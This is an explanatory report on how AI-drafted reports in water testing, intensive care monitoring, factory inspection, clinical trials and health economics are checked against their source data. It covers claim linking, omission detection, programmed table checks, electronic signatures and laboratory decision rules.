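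Because it checks only digits, it would also accept well B's 54 in a sentence about well A. Like the measure of agreement, it allows a 5% difference. In a large dataset, many invented numbers would fall that close to some stored value by chance, so a report with no flags could still contain wrong numbers.

### Why FActScore ranked the method last

Fan and colleagues also scored reports on the 30 trials with two general measures of factual accuracy, FActScore and SelfCheckGPT. Claim-locked reporting ranked last on FActScore, at 0.552, compared with 0.770 for the template and between 0.835 and 0.856 for the other methods. However, it ranked first on SelfCheckGPT, at 0.974.

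Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed their score for biographies checked against Wikipedia. It breaks a text into short statements with one piece of information each and calculates the share that the source supports:

FActScore = supported statements / all statements

Suppose a draft reports that well A contained 42 mg/L, that the limit is 50 mg/L and that well A is above the limit. Two of the three statements are correct, so the draft scores 0.67, even though the water supplier would act only on the false one. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score weights every statement equally and ignores missing facts.

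In one trial of how the body processes a drug, the outcome decreased. A freely written report said it increased, but reused numbers from the article and scored a perfect 1.00. In another trial, the outcome rose from 2.77 to 5.76. The claim-locked report stated this correctly but scored 0.00, because it showed the increase with the two numbers instead of the article's words. Fan and colleagues conclude that the score depends more on shared wording than on whether the statistical relation is correct.

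Their examples show real failures, but the formula is only partly to blame. FActScore's definition makes a reversed direction an unsupported statement, so a report that contains one should never score 1.00. The mistake came from the language model used as judge, which the researchers called once per report, and a better judge might have caught it. Two examples also cannot explain a low average over 120 reports. Another likely cause is that claim-locked reports contain many harmless numbers from outside the supporting passage, which a judge that sees only the passage would count as unsupported.

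There is independent evidence that checking facts one by one can miss how they relate to each other. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged true events in summaries of books and television episodes into a misleading order. They then measured how well each score separated the honest versions from the misleading ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. FActScore reached 50.45, while GPT-4o mini, the small model behind it, reached 64.23 when it judged the whole text at once. These were stories and the models are old, but a statistical report can mislead in a similar way. A report on the brain scans could state both 10,041 and 8 correctly and still present the first as the main finding and the second as a technical detail.

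A favourable SelfCheckGPT score is no more informative. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) samples several answers from a model and treats agreement between them as a sign that they are factual, without using an outside source. Claim-locked reports hardly vary, so they would score well even if the ledger were wrong. To find a reversed direction, a checker has to compare the direction in the text with the direction in the data.

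### The cost of a ledger for each field

The general design carries over across fields, but each field needs its own rules. According to Fan and colleagues, even a minimal version needs a format for the claims, a list of the things they may refer to, a set of risk tags, and patterns for detecting the risks. A water laboratory, for example, would need a rule for values close to the legal limit rather than one about head movement. Someone who knows the field has to write and test these rules.

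Medical records can need far more preparation. *ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for studies based on routine health data. Its main test used records of 1,295 people in a liver cancer study, with 12,847 visits and 54 linked forms. Before any analysis, the system profiles each field's units, plausible ranges, dates and clinical role, and checks clinical meanings against standard medical vocabularies. If it cannot confirm what a field means, the field can be used as an outcome only with a recorded assumption.

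Claim-locked reporting fixes the claims before the text is written, whereas ProCARE lets the model propose claims and filters them afterwards. A claim enters the report only if it traces back to a validated result and a policy allows its type and wording. A purely descriptive analysis may support a claim that two things are associated, but not that one causes the other. The system deletes unsupported claims or rewrites them as limitations.

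A laboratory that issues the same nitrate report every week would probably soon save more time than it spent setting up a ledger, because the report needs only four kinds of claim: below the limit, above it, undetermined and not sampled. For a one-off research report with a new type of analysis, writing the rules could take longer than writing the report by hand. The claim builder also makes only the claims its designers foresaw, so the chemist who signs the report relies on the people who wrote the rules as well as on the measurements.

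## Hospital monitoring and factory inspection: auditing reports written from sensor records

In intensive care or on a production line, software may have to turn video or photographs into records before a report can be written, whereas a report on well water starts from existing laboratory measurements. If the software makes a mistake in a record, the report can repeat it while still linking correctly to that record. Two systems published in October 2026 work this way. TRACER writes hourly reports on hospital patients, and SGDB reports whether a product has the right parts in the right places.

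### From bedside video to an hourly report

In *TRACER*, Durante, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that answers questions about days of video from an intensive care unit. Two cameras film each patient. For every minute, a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) processes 60 frames from each camera and answers "yes", "no" or "unable to identify" for each of 15 actions, such as turning the head or talking. Software then merges the answers into one record per minute, counting an action as present if either camera shows it.

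At the end of each hour, a language model receives the 60 one-minute records and a list, from the patient's health record, of the medication given in that hour. It writes a report with six sections: movement, contact with clinicians, notable moments, medication, the timing of activity relative to medication, and a brief summary. The prompt requires a time for every event, so each event should point to one or more minutes of video.

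Another model, the agent, answers clinicians' questions. It can read the hourly reports, search the minute records, and query the health record or a minute of video. It can therefore use a report written by a different model as evidence.

The minute records, which Durante and colleagues built with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, are much less reliable than a laboratory measurement. On 397 one-minute clips that people had labelled, the model found 53% of the actions present, and about three quarters of the actions it reported were correct. Merging two cameras should recover some of the missed actions. The stored record also turns "unable to identify" into "no", but this matters little because the model answered "unable to identify" only once in 29,775 labels. When it missed an action, it nearly always answered "no". A claim that a patient lay still for ten minutes can therefore be wrong even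 when it matches its records.

### Ten reports and 153 claims

Durante and colleagues audited ten hourly reports, five from each of two patients. They extracted every claim about a minute, an action, a medication or a relation in time or cause, and compared it with the minute records and the medication record:

| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 129 | 84.3% |
| Cited minutes only partly match | 12 | 7.8% |
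| False statement that no medication was given | 3 | 2.0% |
| Same false statement repeated in a later section | 3 | 2.0% |
| False statement that an action was absent | 3 | 2.0% |
| Misleading rating of overall movement | 3 | 2.0% |

"Supported" means a claim matches the records. The researchers did not compare the claims with the video. They also tolerated some timing errors, counting a claim as a partial match only if fewer than 80% of the cited minutes showed the action, so a claim about ten minutes of arm movement could pass with two of the minutes wrong.

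Every claim that named a drug gave the right drug, dose, route and minute. The only errors in the medication sections were false absences. In three of the ten reports, the model wrote that the patient had received no medication during an hour in which the record shows a dose. Ten reports are too few to estimate how common this error is. If they were a random sample, the true share of reports with it could be between about 7% and 65%.

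The false absences all spread to the next section, which relates the patient's activity to medication, and caused all three errors there. A language model writes in order, so each false sentence was already part of its input when it reached that section. Suppose a nurse gives a sedative at 14:20 and the patient stops moving at 14:30. In a report with this error, the physician would read a description of the stillness and two statements that there was no drug to explain it. The physician might take the second statement as confirmation of the first, although both come from the same mistake.

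Durante and colleagues do not explain what caused the mistake. The model may have overlooked the medication list, or the software may have given it an empty list, for example because of a time-zone error. A better model would help only in the first case.

The agent might repeat the error in its answers. Its prompt includes an instruction to treat the video tool's answers as evidence to weigh rather than the truth, but no such warning about the hourly reports. The prompt also includes an instruction to use at least two tools or queries where possible, and direct access to the health record is a good defence. Three agent models averaged 31% on 26 multiple-choice questions about the health record when they had only the minute records and hourly reports, and 97% when they could also query the health record. Part of this gap is because the reports contain few of the nurses' measurements. The researchers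 did not measure how often the agent answered wrongly because a report had wrongly described something as absent.

### Linking a statement that nothing happened

A claim that a patient received a drug at 14:20 can link to one entry in the medication record, but a claim that the patient received nothing between 14:00 and 15:00 has no such entry, so it has to link to a search. The link should show which list the software searched, the patient, hours and filters it used, and that it found nothing.

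If a correct search finds no record of a drug, the patient may not have received one, but a nurse may also have given it without entering it yet, or the entry may use a brand name that the filter missed. The agent's prompt covers some of these cases with the rule "Zero rows or zero events never prove absence". It instructs the agent to check the dates, remove filters and widen the time window before concluding that there was nothing. The prompt for the hourly reports has no such rule, and one of its examples of acceptable wording is "no movement detected min 0-18".

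Ordinary software could have caught all three false absences by counting the medication entries for the hour. It could also print the count directly, as "0 entries between 14:00 and 15:00". In a claim ledger, that would be a claim whose value is zero and whose source is the search.

### Checking from the records to the text

Durante and colleagues point out that neither auditing claims nor linking them to records can reveal omissions. If the three reports had not mentioned medication, the six false statements would have disappeared and the share of supported claims would have risen from 84% to 88%, but the physician would still not have known about the drugs.

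Omissions may be more common than invented statements. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' charts, in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. Such summaries draw mainly on free-text notes, so the proportions may differ for reports written from structured data.

Finding an omission means working in the opposite direction, from the source to the text. Lin and colleagues divide the task into deciding which facts belong in the report and checking whether the report contains them:

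omissions = required facts − reported facts

It is difficult to decide what belongs in a summary when working with free text. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a check that flags any fact in the health record, such as three days of intravenous antibiotics, that has no close counterpart in the summary. On a long record, this check would also flag most of what a good summary leaves out on purpose.

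Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes would appear in the clinician's own summary. A language model then checks whether the new summary leaves out any of the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two physicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, 5.6 of the ten were confirmed by at least one physician. Because the model learns from past summaries, it will rank important information low if clinicians regularly leave it out.

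Simply asking a model whether anything is missing works badly. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed a known fact from notes of medical consultations, which are also free text, and measured how often a model scored the damaged note lower than the intact one. Results ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across eight versions of the test, where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers added or altered a fact instead, results were between 0.79 and 0.94.

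The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

Structured data should make reports easier to check because software can compare identifiers instead of meanings. *XQDT* (2026) describes a checker that compares a text with its source data in both directions. It lists missing, unsupported and inconsistent facts, and a model uses the list to revise the text.

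For the nitrate report, the list of required facts is the sampling plan. Software takes each well in the plan, looks up its measurement, and then looks in the draft for a claim about that well's nitrate:

| Required by the plan | Measurement | Claim in the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate in well A | 42 ± 3 mg/L | Yes | Covered |
| Nitrate in well B | 54 ± 6 mg/L | Yes | Covered |
| Nitrate in well C | None | No | Omission |

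The check has to start from the plan rather than the laboratory's results. Well C has no result, so a program that went through only the results would pass the draft. Lin and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it can only flag sentences that exist in the notes. Similarly, a hospital's medication record lists the doses that nurses gave, so a check for doses that a physician ordered but nobody gave would have to start from the orders.

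The program also has to look for a claim about nitrate in well C, rather than for the words "well C". If the draft's introduction says that the supplier asked about wells A, B and C, a simple text search would find "well C" even though the claim about nitrate is missing.

Someone then has to find out why the result is missing. The bottle may have broken on the way to the laboratory, the analysis may be unfinished, or nobody may have taken a sample. "Well C was not sampled" is true only in the last case. If the technician writes in the field log that a locked gate prevented sampling, the report can link the statement to that entry.

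### SGDB: a contract for inspection reports

*SGDB* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects photographs for missing, surplus or wrongly arranged parts. Vision models identify and measure the objects, and ordinary software checks the results against a set of rules. Each check produces a record with an evidence identifier, the observed value, the requirement and the objects involved.

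A language model then writes the explanation. It receives the identifiers and the outcomes in words, for example that a length is above its upper bound, but not the photograph or any measured values. In one report it wrote "The screw length exceeds the upper bound", with the identifier E05. Next to that sentence, the software printed the observed length of 428.22 pixels and the permitted range of 196.08 to 363.12 pixels, directly from record E05.

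Before the text appears, software checks it against what Ji and colleagues call a contract. The text must:

- give the same decision as the inspection software
- cite every identifier the model received, and no others
- contain no numbers
- name any measurement that was unavailable.

The software also looks for certain contradictory words. If the text fails a check, the reader gets the structured record instead. This is stricter than SymGen, which accepts numbers typed as plain digits.

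The rule on unavailable measurements covers gaps like the one well C left. In a photograph of a table setting with no spoon, the system could not check the order of the utensils. The report cites the missing spoon and marks the utensil order measurement as unavailable.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the system attaches measurements to the right objects. In each of 3,136 trials, they removed one object's measurement. SGDB always kept the object in its count and marked the measurement as unavailable. A simpler method, which gives each object the nearest suitable measurement, used another object's measurement in 720 trials, or 23%. This is the same mistake as assigning well B's 54 to well A, but it happens before anyone writes the report, so the claim would appear correct when checked against its linked record. Such gaps were rare in the test photographs, where only one of 51,158 objects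 had no matching measurement.

### Seventy accepted reports

To test the contract, Ji and colleagues generated 63 reports in English and 7 in Chinese, and all 70 passed. The software rejected all 50 of the corruptions they introduced deliberately. Some of these changed the decision, the identifiers or the coverage of the evidence, and others added numbers or unsupported causes.

The researchers describe the contract as a set of "mechanical preservation checks", and the test shows that the program enforces its own rules. The reports were short, averaging little more than one claim each. With no failures in 70 reports, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. The contract was designed to catch the kinds of corruption tested. These did not include a reversed comparison, such as "below the lower bound" for a screw that is too long, and a list of contradictory words may miss an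 unusual phrasing of that error.

A report can also pass while leaving out faults, because the contract requires only the evidence that the software has selected. SGDB gives each rule a score z for how far the object departs from normal examples, and combines the scores:

total = largest z + 0.01 × sum of all z

If the total score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and the report cites the smallest set of rules that would have been enough to trigger it. Across 5,725 alarms, an average of 1.99 rules scored above zero, but the reports cited an average of 1.01. For breakfast boxes, the averages were 5.9 and 1.0. Several rules can respond to the same fault, so the reports omit fewer separate faults than these figures suggest. The full record includes the omitted faults, but a packer who reads only the report might correct one fault and see the box fail again.

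The contract also does not test whether the records are right. One photograph of cookies shows an arrangement that the dataset labels as faulty. SGDB classified it as normal and reported that all the required counts were satisfied, with four identifiers and four matching observed counts. The software may have misread the photograph, or its rules may not have covered the fault. An inspector who followed the four links would find nothing wrong and would have to look at the photograph itself to find the fault.

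False alarms come with equally complete evidence. An average of 11.4% of the normal photographs triggered an alarm in the larger dataset, compared with 1.4% in the smaller one. Ji and colleagues looked at the public test photographs while developing the system, so the rates could be higher on a new product.

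## Clinical-trial and health-economic reports: programmed checks, expert approval and electronic signature

A clinical trial report is built from structured data and signed by an expert, and regulators have rules for both the data and the signature. The same patients appear in dozens of tables, which can contradict each other even if every sentence in the report matches the table it cites. Checking the report therefore requires comparing the tables with each other as well as following the links from sentences to tables.

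### From one patient's nausea to a study report

Suppose a patient in a trial tells a nurse that she has felt queasy since Tuesday. The hospital records an adverse event, which is any unwanted medical occurrence during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. Data managers code "queasy" as "nausea" and store it in SDTM, a standard format for collected trial data. Statisticians then build datasets in a second standard, ADaM, which adds derived facts, such as whether the nausea began after the first dose. A program counts the patients with nausea and prints a table row, "Nausea: 31 (20.7%)", which a medical writer turns into a sentence.

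The percentage depends on which patients are in the denominator. If the trial assigned 155 people to the drug and 150 of them took it, 31 patients are 20.7% of those who took it and 20.0% of those assigned. Either figure looks plausible in a table, but a report that mixes the two contradicts itself.

The report's layout follows E3, a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug rules between the European Union, Japan and the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published it as *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996). Summary tables go in the text or in their own section, and listings of individual patients go in an appendix. For each adverse event, the listing gives the severity, the timing, whether it was judged related to the drug, and both the standard term and the investigator's original term, so a reader can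 trace "nausea" back to "queasy".

E3 is much older than language models, but it already requires a form of provenance. Every table has to identify the set of patients it covers, and the report has to mark any derived value and explain how the statisticians obtained it. The report should also contain enough patient data for a regulator to repeat the critical analyses.

The physicians leading the trial, called the principal or coordinating investigators, sign the report if the regulator requires it. Otherwise, the responsible medical officer of the sponsor, usually the drug company, signs. In the sample form, the signatory states that they have read the report and that, to the best of their knowledge, it "accurately describes the conduct and results of the study". The form lists the study's authors on a separate line, so the signatory need not have written any of the report.

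A report with its appendices can run to thousands of pages, so the signatory can't recalculate all the tables. The signatory's confirmation therefore depends heavily on checks done by other people. Companies commonly have a second programmer produce important results independently, and reviewers then read through the tables.

### PROVE: programmed rules for tables

Contradictions can remain after these checks. In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026), Lu, Zheng and Han cite published corrections to briefing documents for the FDA's cancer drug advisers. The errors included incorrect arithmetic and denominators, and some were in the FDA's own documents.

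The three statisticians, who work at the drug companies Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, built a checking system called PROVE. It reads the finished tables, usually Word files, and turns each cell into a record with its clinical meaning, patient group and location in the source file. It then connects related records in a graph. For example, it links the number of patients with serious adverse events to the number with any adverse event and to the listing of individual patients.

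Ordinary programs check the numbers in this graph. One rule recalculates each percentage from its count and denominator, and others test whether categories add up to their total or whether two tables match. E3's sample chart of patients leaving a trial would pass the test of totals. In one treatment group, 340 patients start, 281 finish and 59 withdraw, and the counts for the seven withdrawal reasons add up to 59. Across all five groups, these counts add up to 363, the difference between the 1,724 patients who received medication and the 1,361 who completed the study.

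The language model is optional and only interprets language. It can recognise that "participants with at least one SAE" means patients with serious adverse events, find the passage in the statistical analysis plan that specifies how a result should have been calculated, and suggest points to review. A program or a person determines whether a number is wrong.

### A serious count that is too high

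Suppose the safety table for the invented trial contains these rows:

| Patients with | Drug group (150 patients) |
|---|---|
| At least one adverse event | 36 (24.0%) |
| At least one serious adverse event | 42 (28.0%) |

The percentage rule finds nothing wrong, because 100 × 42 / 150 is 28.0. But every patient with a serious adverse event also has an adverse event, so the second count cannot be larger than the first:

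patients with a serious event ≤ patients with any event

The program reports a value of 42 where at most 36 was possible, and points to both cells. These two cells aren't enough to determine whether 42 is too high or 36 is too low, but the patient listing contains 42 serious events and only 24 different patients, because some patients had more than one event. Whoever programmed the table had counted events in one row and patients in the other, and the correct entry is 24 (16.0%).

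If the 24 patients had suffered only 30 serious events between them, the table would have shown 30 (20.0%). Because 30 is below 36, both rules would have passed it, and only a comparison with the listing would have found the mistake.

No comparison between tables would reveal an event that the hospital never entered, because every table would agree on the wrong count.

### Errors in ten invented trials

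To test PROVE, Lu and colleagues simulated ten lung cancer trials, from the raw patient data to the finished tables. For each trial, they kept one clean copy of the tables and put 15 random errors into another. They also reworded some of the labels, as different companies might, and compared four ways of matching the new labels to the terms in the rules. Exact matching needs the same words, fuzzy matching allows similar spelling, embedding matching compares numerical representations of meaning, and the fourth method used ChatGPT 5.2.

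Seven biostatisticians each reviewed one of the altered sets without AI, although they could write their own checking programs. The table shows average results with the reworded labels:

| Method | Errors found by the intended rule | Errors found by any rule | Findings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 47.4% | 52.7% | 98.6% |
| Fuzzy matching | 47.4% | 58.8% | 98.6% |
| Embedding matching | 47.4% | 52.7% | 98.6% |
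| Language model | 99.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Biostatisticians | 46.7% | 46.7% | 52.6% |

(The last column is for the intended rule. For the biostatisticians, who had no rules to match, both measures of errors found are the same.)

With the original labels, all four automated methods found every error and raised no false alarms. The programs that check the numbers were the same throughout, so the model only contributed by recognising the reworded labels. When the simpler methods failed to recognise a label, the check for that row probably never ran. A reviewer who sees no warning cannot tell whether the number passed its check or was never checked, so a system like this should also list the cells it did not check.

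The programs check the numbers, but the model influences which numbers they compare. If the model treated "events leading to hospital admission" as the total for all adverse events, the program would correctly apply a rule to the wrong cells. The 99.3% suggests such mistakes were rare in this test. Lu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the matching directly, because that would require a separate set of correct answers for the labels.

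The comparison with the biostatisticians favours PROVE because the researchers chose every error from the types that its rules cover. They say that the result does not show how many errors PROVE would find in real reports. An experienced statistician could notice a misleading footnote or an implausible treatment effect that every rule missed. The reviewers also had little time. They had to spend at least 15 minutes, and the researchers encouraged them to continue for up to another 45. Some of the reviewers' false alarms were in cells close to the real error and could still have led a colleague to it.

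Even so, this is a rare test of professionals looking for seeded errors in structured data, and they missed more than half of them. The best reviewer found 67% and the worst found 20%. Each reviewer checked a different set of tables, so part of the gap may come from differences in the errors rather than in the reviewers.

The test covered tables and listings, and not the prose of a study report, which could still describe a correct table wrongly.

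### Drafting health-economic reports at AstraZeneca

A drug company also has to persuade health systems to pay for its product. It often submits a spreadsheet that estimates the drug's costs and benefits, with a technical report that explains the inputs, methods and results. *An End-to-End LLM Pipeline for Health Economic Technical Reports* (Verhoek, Serip and Zhang), an abstract for the ISPOR Europe 2026 conference, describes a system that drafts these reports. Verhoek, Serip and Zhang work for AstraZeneca, so this is the company's own account, and an abstract leaves little room for detail.

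The pipeline first checks whether the publisher's licence allows AI processing of each source. Anthropic's Claude then extracts the inputs, methods and results from the Excel file and drafts a Word document. The extraction uses "static inspection", which normally means reading the stored cells and formulas without running the model. Finally, the pipeline produces a separate file of references for citation software and flags the fields the AI filled in, so that a person can verify them.

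Verhoek and colleagues tested the pipeline on six cases, one of them a cancer-style survival model with 54 sheets. A draft cost $2 to $7 and took 1.5 to 8 hours, compared with 5 to 15 days of expert work. The abstract doesn't state whether the 1.5 to 8 hours include the expert's review.

Expert reviewers made between 13 and 17 comments on each of the first four reports. The team then improved the prompts and switched to Claude Opus 4.6, and the next two reports received no comments. This is encouraging, but two reports are very few, and they described different spreadsheets from the first four. The improvement could come from the prompts, the newer model or easier spreadsheets.

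The number of comments also depends on the reviewer as much as on the draft. Comments may concern style, and a reviewer who did not read the draft would also make none. The biostatisticians who tested PROVE's tables missed more than half of the errors, so a lack of comments is weak evidence that a report is correct. Adding known errors to a few drafts would have shown how much weight to give a result of zero comments. The abstract does not report how many numbers matched the spreadsheet, and it does not mention links from numbers in the report to spreadsheet cells.

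Only 85% to 90% of the reference details were accurate at first, despite the phrase "hallucination-free citations" in the paper's title. All the reference files opened correctly in the citation software, and every citation in the text had an entry in the file. Neither check would detect a wrong year or a misspelt author's name, so the flags for human verification are necessary and someone has to act on them.

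### What an electronic signature has to contain

For records that companies submit to the FDA or keep under its regulations, the American rule on electronic signatures is 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), which the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) publishes in its current form. A signature that meets its requirements counts as equivalent to one on paper. The main requirements answer different questions that an inspector might ask about a signed trial report:

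| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who signed, and when? | The signed record shows the signer's printed name and the date and time. |
| In what role? | It states the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. |
| Does the signature belong to this report? | A link ties the two together, so that nobody can move the signature to another record by ordinary means. |
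| Has anyone changed the report? | A secure audit trail records the time of every entry that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and keeps earlier information visible. |
| Could someone else have signed? | Each signature belongs to one person, whose identity the organisation has verified. |

These requirements are useful even for a report drafted by AI. If a medical officer changes "caused" to "was associated with" before signing and a colleague changes it back afterwards, the audit trail records both edits. The stated meaning of each signature also matters, because a statistician who signs as an author, a physician who signs to approve and a chemist who authorises a laboratory report are making different commitments.

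The audit trail records changes but not reading, and Part 11 does not require companies to log which pages or links the signatory opened.

Part 11 makes it easier to sign several records in a row. When a signature is based on an identification code and a password, the first signing in a session requires both, but the password alone can be enough for later signings in the same uninterrupted session. This saves time whether or not the signer has read the reports.

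Other provisions come closer to requiring careful checking. Companies must have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures, though the stated aim is to deter falsification. They must also validate their systems for accuracy and, where appropriate, use software to enforce the order of steps. A company could use such software to block a signature until someone had responded to every warning from a system like PROVE. This would show that each warning had received a response, but a hurried reviewer could still dismiss them all.

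### Europe's rules for medicine factories

The European Union is revising Annex 11, on computerised systems, and drafting a new Annex 22, on AI, which address similar questions. Both are part of the guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), so they apply to reports from medicine factories, such as those on faulty batches, and not to clinical study reports. For trials, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is preparing a separate annex on computerised systems. EMA expected a mature draft in late 2026, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting on data and AI.

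The current Annex 11 dates from June 2011 and is five pages long. The draft revision published in July 2025 has 19 pages, as the consultant Maruccia notes in *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*. The inspectors' work plan, reproduced in GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP guide*, set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for the revision, in parallel with Annex 22. In February 2026 EMA expected to finish Annex 22 by the end of the year, but the expected date in the June minutes was early 2027, and on 4 November it was still a draft.

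The draft of Annex 22 excludes generative AI, including language models, from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, qualified people must check that the output is suitable. The exclusion may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that many respondents wanted rules based on the risk of each use rather than a ban on a technology. EMA held a workshop on the draft in summer 2026, and its event page, *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*, describes the response to the consultation as still under consideration.

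Annex 22 would go further than Part 11 in one respect, by having companies measure how well reviewers perform. According to compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 2026), a company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision would have to monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. It would also have to keep records and might have to have every output reviewed. Bhandari finds that most companies have much more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently.

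Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. To show that it does, a company first has to measure how well its staff do the job now. Regular tests with seeded errors would be one way to measure both the staff and the model.

Reviewing each output carefully may still not be enough. One of Bhandari's clients used an AI tool to rate the risk of factory incidents from free-text descriptions rather than structured data. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. But when the company compared several months of ratings, it found that one packaging site had never received a "high". The tool's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, and its ratings were lower when words such as "sterile" were missing. Some of the incidents should have been rated high, but reviewers could not have known this from any single report.

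## Laboratory and police reports: what the signature asserts and what the file must keep

The chemist who signs the nitrate report works under different rules from the physician who signs a trial report. Accredited testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025 (2017), an international standard that makes the laboratory responsible for its reports and requires a named person to authorise each one. California's 2025 law on AI-drafted police reports is stricter because it requires the officer to vouch personally for the facts and the police agency to keep the software's first draft.

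### What a laboratory report has to contain

Tomase (2024), in *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Section 7.8 “Reporting of Results”*, a training presentation for the accreditation body PJLA, sets out the standard's clauses on reports. Several of them matter for the three wells:

| The report must include | In the nitrate report |
|---|---|
| The person who authorised it | The chemist's name |
| The uncertainty, if it affects the comparison with a limit | 54 ± 6 mg/L for well B |
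| The sampling plan, where relevant | The plan that lists wells A, B and C |
| A label on any data from the customer | For example, the depth of each well |
| A notice if the laboratory did not take the samples | "The results apply to the samples as received" |

The last row limits what the chemist vouches for. If the supplier's staff swapped two bottles at the wellhead, the report would still be right about the samples as received.

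Someone also has to review and authorise the results before the laboratory releases them. NIST's *ISO/IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018), a comparison by the US standards institute, shows no equivalent of this clause in the 2005 edition. The clause does not prescribe how to review the results or require a second reader. Tomase notes that the report has to name the authorising person even when that person also did the test.

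The standard requires the laboratory to authorise people for specific tasks, and permission to release results is separate from permission to give opinions. Suppose a language model adds that the nitrate in well B "probably comes from fertiliser". That is an opinion, so the laboratory has to label it as one, document the basis for it, and have someone authorised to give opinions release it. A chemist who checked only the numbers could sign the report without noticing that the sentence needed these steps.

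The laboratory must keep every report it issues. It also has to keep the history of its data, according to *Technical Records*, an unsigned online summary of another clause. If a technician corrects 42 to 62, the file should contain both values, the date, what changed, who changed it and who checked the data. An error found after release requires an amendment or a new report that refers to the old one. The new report need not show what changed, according to an answer from the standard's maintenance group in European Accreditation's *FAQ*, so a customer may have to compare the two versions.

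These reporting clauses cover issued reports and do not mention drafts, so a laboratory could probably comply with them without keeping a language model's first draft.

### Two rules for 54 ± 6

If the supplier asks whether well B passes, the laboratory needs a decision rule, which sets out how to account for uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association of accreditation bodies, explains several. Under the simplest, called simple acceptance, the laboratory compares the measured value with the limit, so well B fails because 54 is above 50.

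Another rule adds a guard band, a margin around the limit. With a margin equal to the uncertainty, there are four possible results for well B:

| Measured value | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 44 mg/L | Pass |
| 44 to 50 mg/L | Conditional pass |
| 50 to 56 mg/L | Conditional fail |
| Above 56 mg/L | Fail |

Well B is now a "conditional fail". ILAC also lists a lenient rule, labeled "uncritical", that rejects a result only if it exceeds the limit by more than the uncertainty. Under that rule the laboratory would not reject well B, because 54 is below 56.

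If the ± 6 covers about 95% of a normal distribution, one standard uncertainty is 3 mg/L, and the result is 4/3 = 1.33 standard uncertainties above the limit. With no other information about the well, the probability that the true value exceeds 50 mg/L is about 91%. The measurement is the same under each rule, but the rules guard against different mistakes. For speeding tickets, ILAC cites a guard band that gives 99.9% certainty that the driver broke the limit. A driver who was only 91% likely to have broken it would go free, which seems right when the aim is to avoid punishing the innocent. Someone who drinks from well B would probably prefer a rule that errs toward declaring the water over the limit.

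A provenance link to the measurement doesn't show which rule applies, so the laboratory and the customer have to agree on one before the work starts, unless a law or specification already fixes it. The report has to state which rule the laboratory applied. The laboratory could also store the rule as a record and link the word "fails" to it. A reviewer could then check that the report followed the rule, though not that the rule was a good choice.

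The claim ledger's entry for well B also depends on the rule. Under simple acceptance, "undetermined" would be the wrong verdict even if all the numbers were correct.

For drinking water in the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) does not allow measurement uncertainty to serve as extra tolerance above a limit, so a supplier could not use the ± 6 to treat 54 as a pass. The directive also caps the uncertainty for nitrate at 15% of the limit, or 7.5 mg/L, and the uncertainty of well B's result is within that cap.

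The cap matters because simple acceptance is only as reliable as the measurement. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, notes that a value exactly at the limit has a 50% risk of a wrong decision. UKAS therefore accepts simple acceptance only with a condition on the uncertainty, such as a maximum. Without one, a laboratory could report 49 ± 30 as a pass.

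According to UKAS, a laboratory should not make a statement of conformity unless the customer has asked for one. It may print the limit next to the result if the customer wants it, but without suggesting that the result passes or fails. A language model asked for a readable summary could easily add "which is within the limit". A reviewer who checked the comparison would find it correct, but the statement would still be a mistake because nobody had requested it or agreed on a rule for it.

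### Author, reviewer and approver in engineering

Engineering firms often divide the work among several people. For *Supporting the generation of engineering analysis reports with Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Söderqvist and Mare (2024) interviewed eight engineers at GKN Aerospace in Sweden. One engineer performs an analysis, such as of an engine part's strength, and writes the report. A reviewer comments on it, and an approver reads it and makes the final decision.

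People wrote these reports without AI, so the interviews show how well such a chain works before a language model is involved. The reviewers were unsure how deep a review should go. One asked whether to read a whole analysis script or only parts of it, and which parts. Some could not find the files a report cited because the files were still in temporary storage. Under time pressure, reviewers sometimes skipped the external files. The report's numbers come from these files, so a reviewer who skips them can check only whether the text makes sense.

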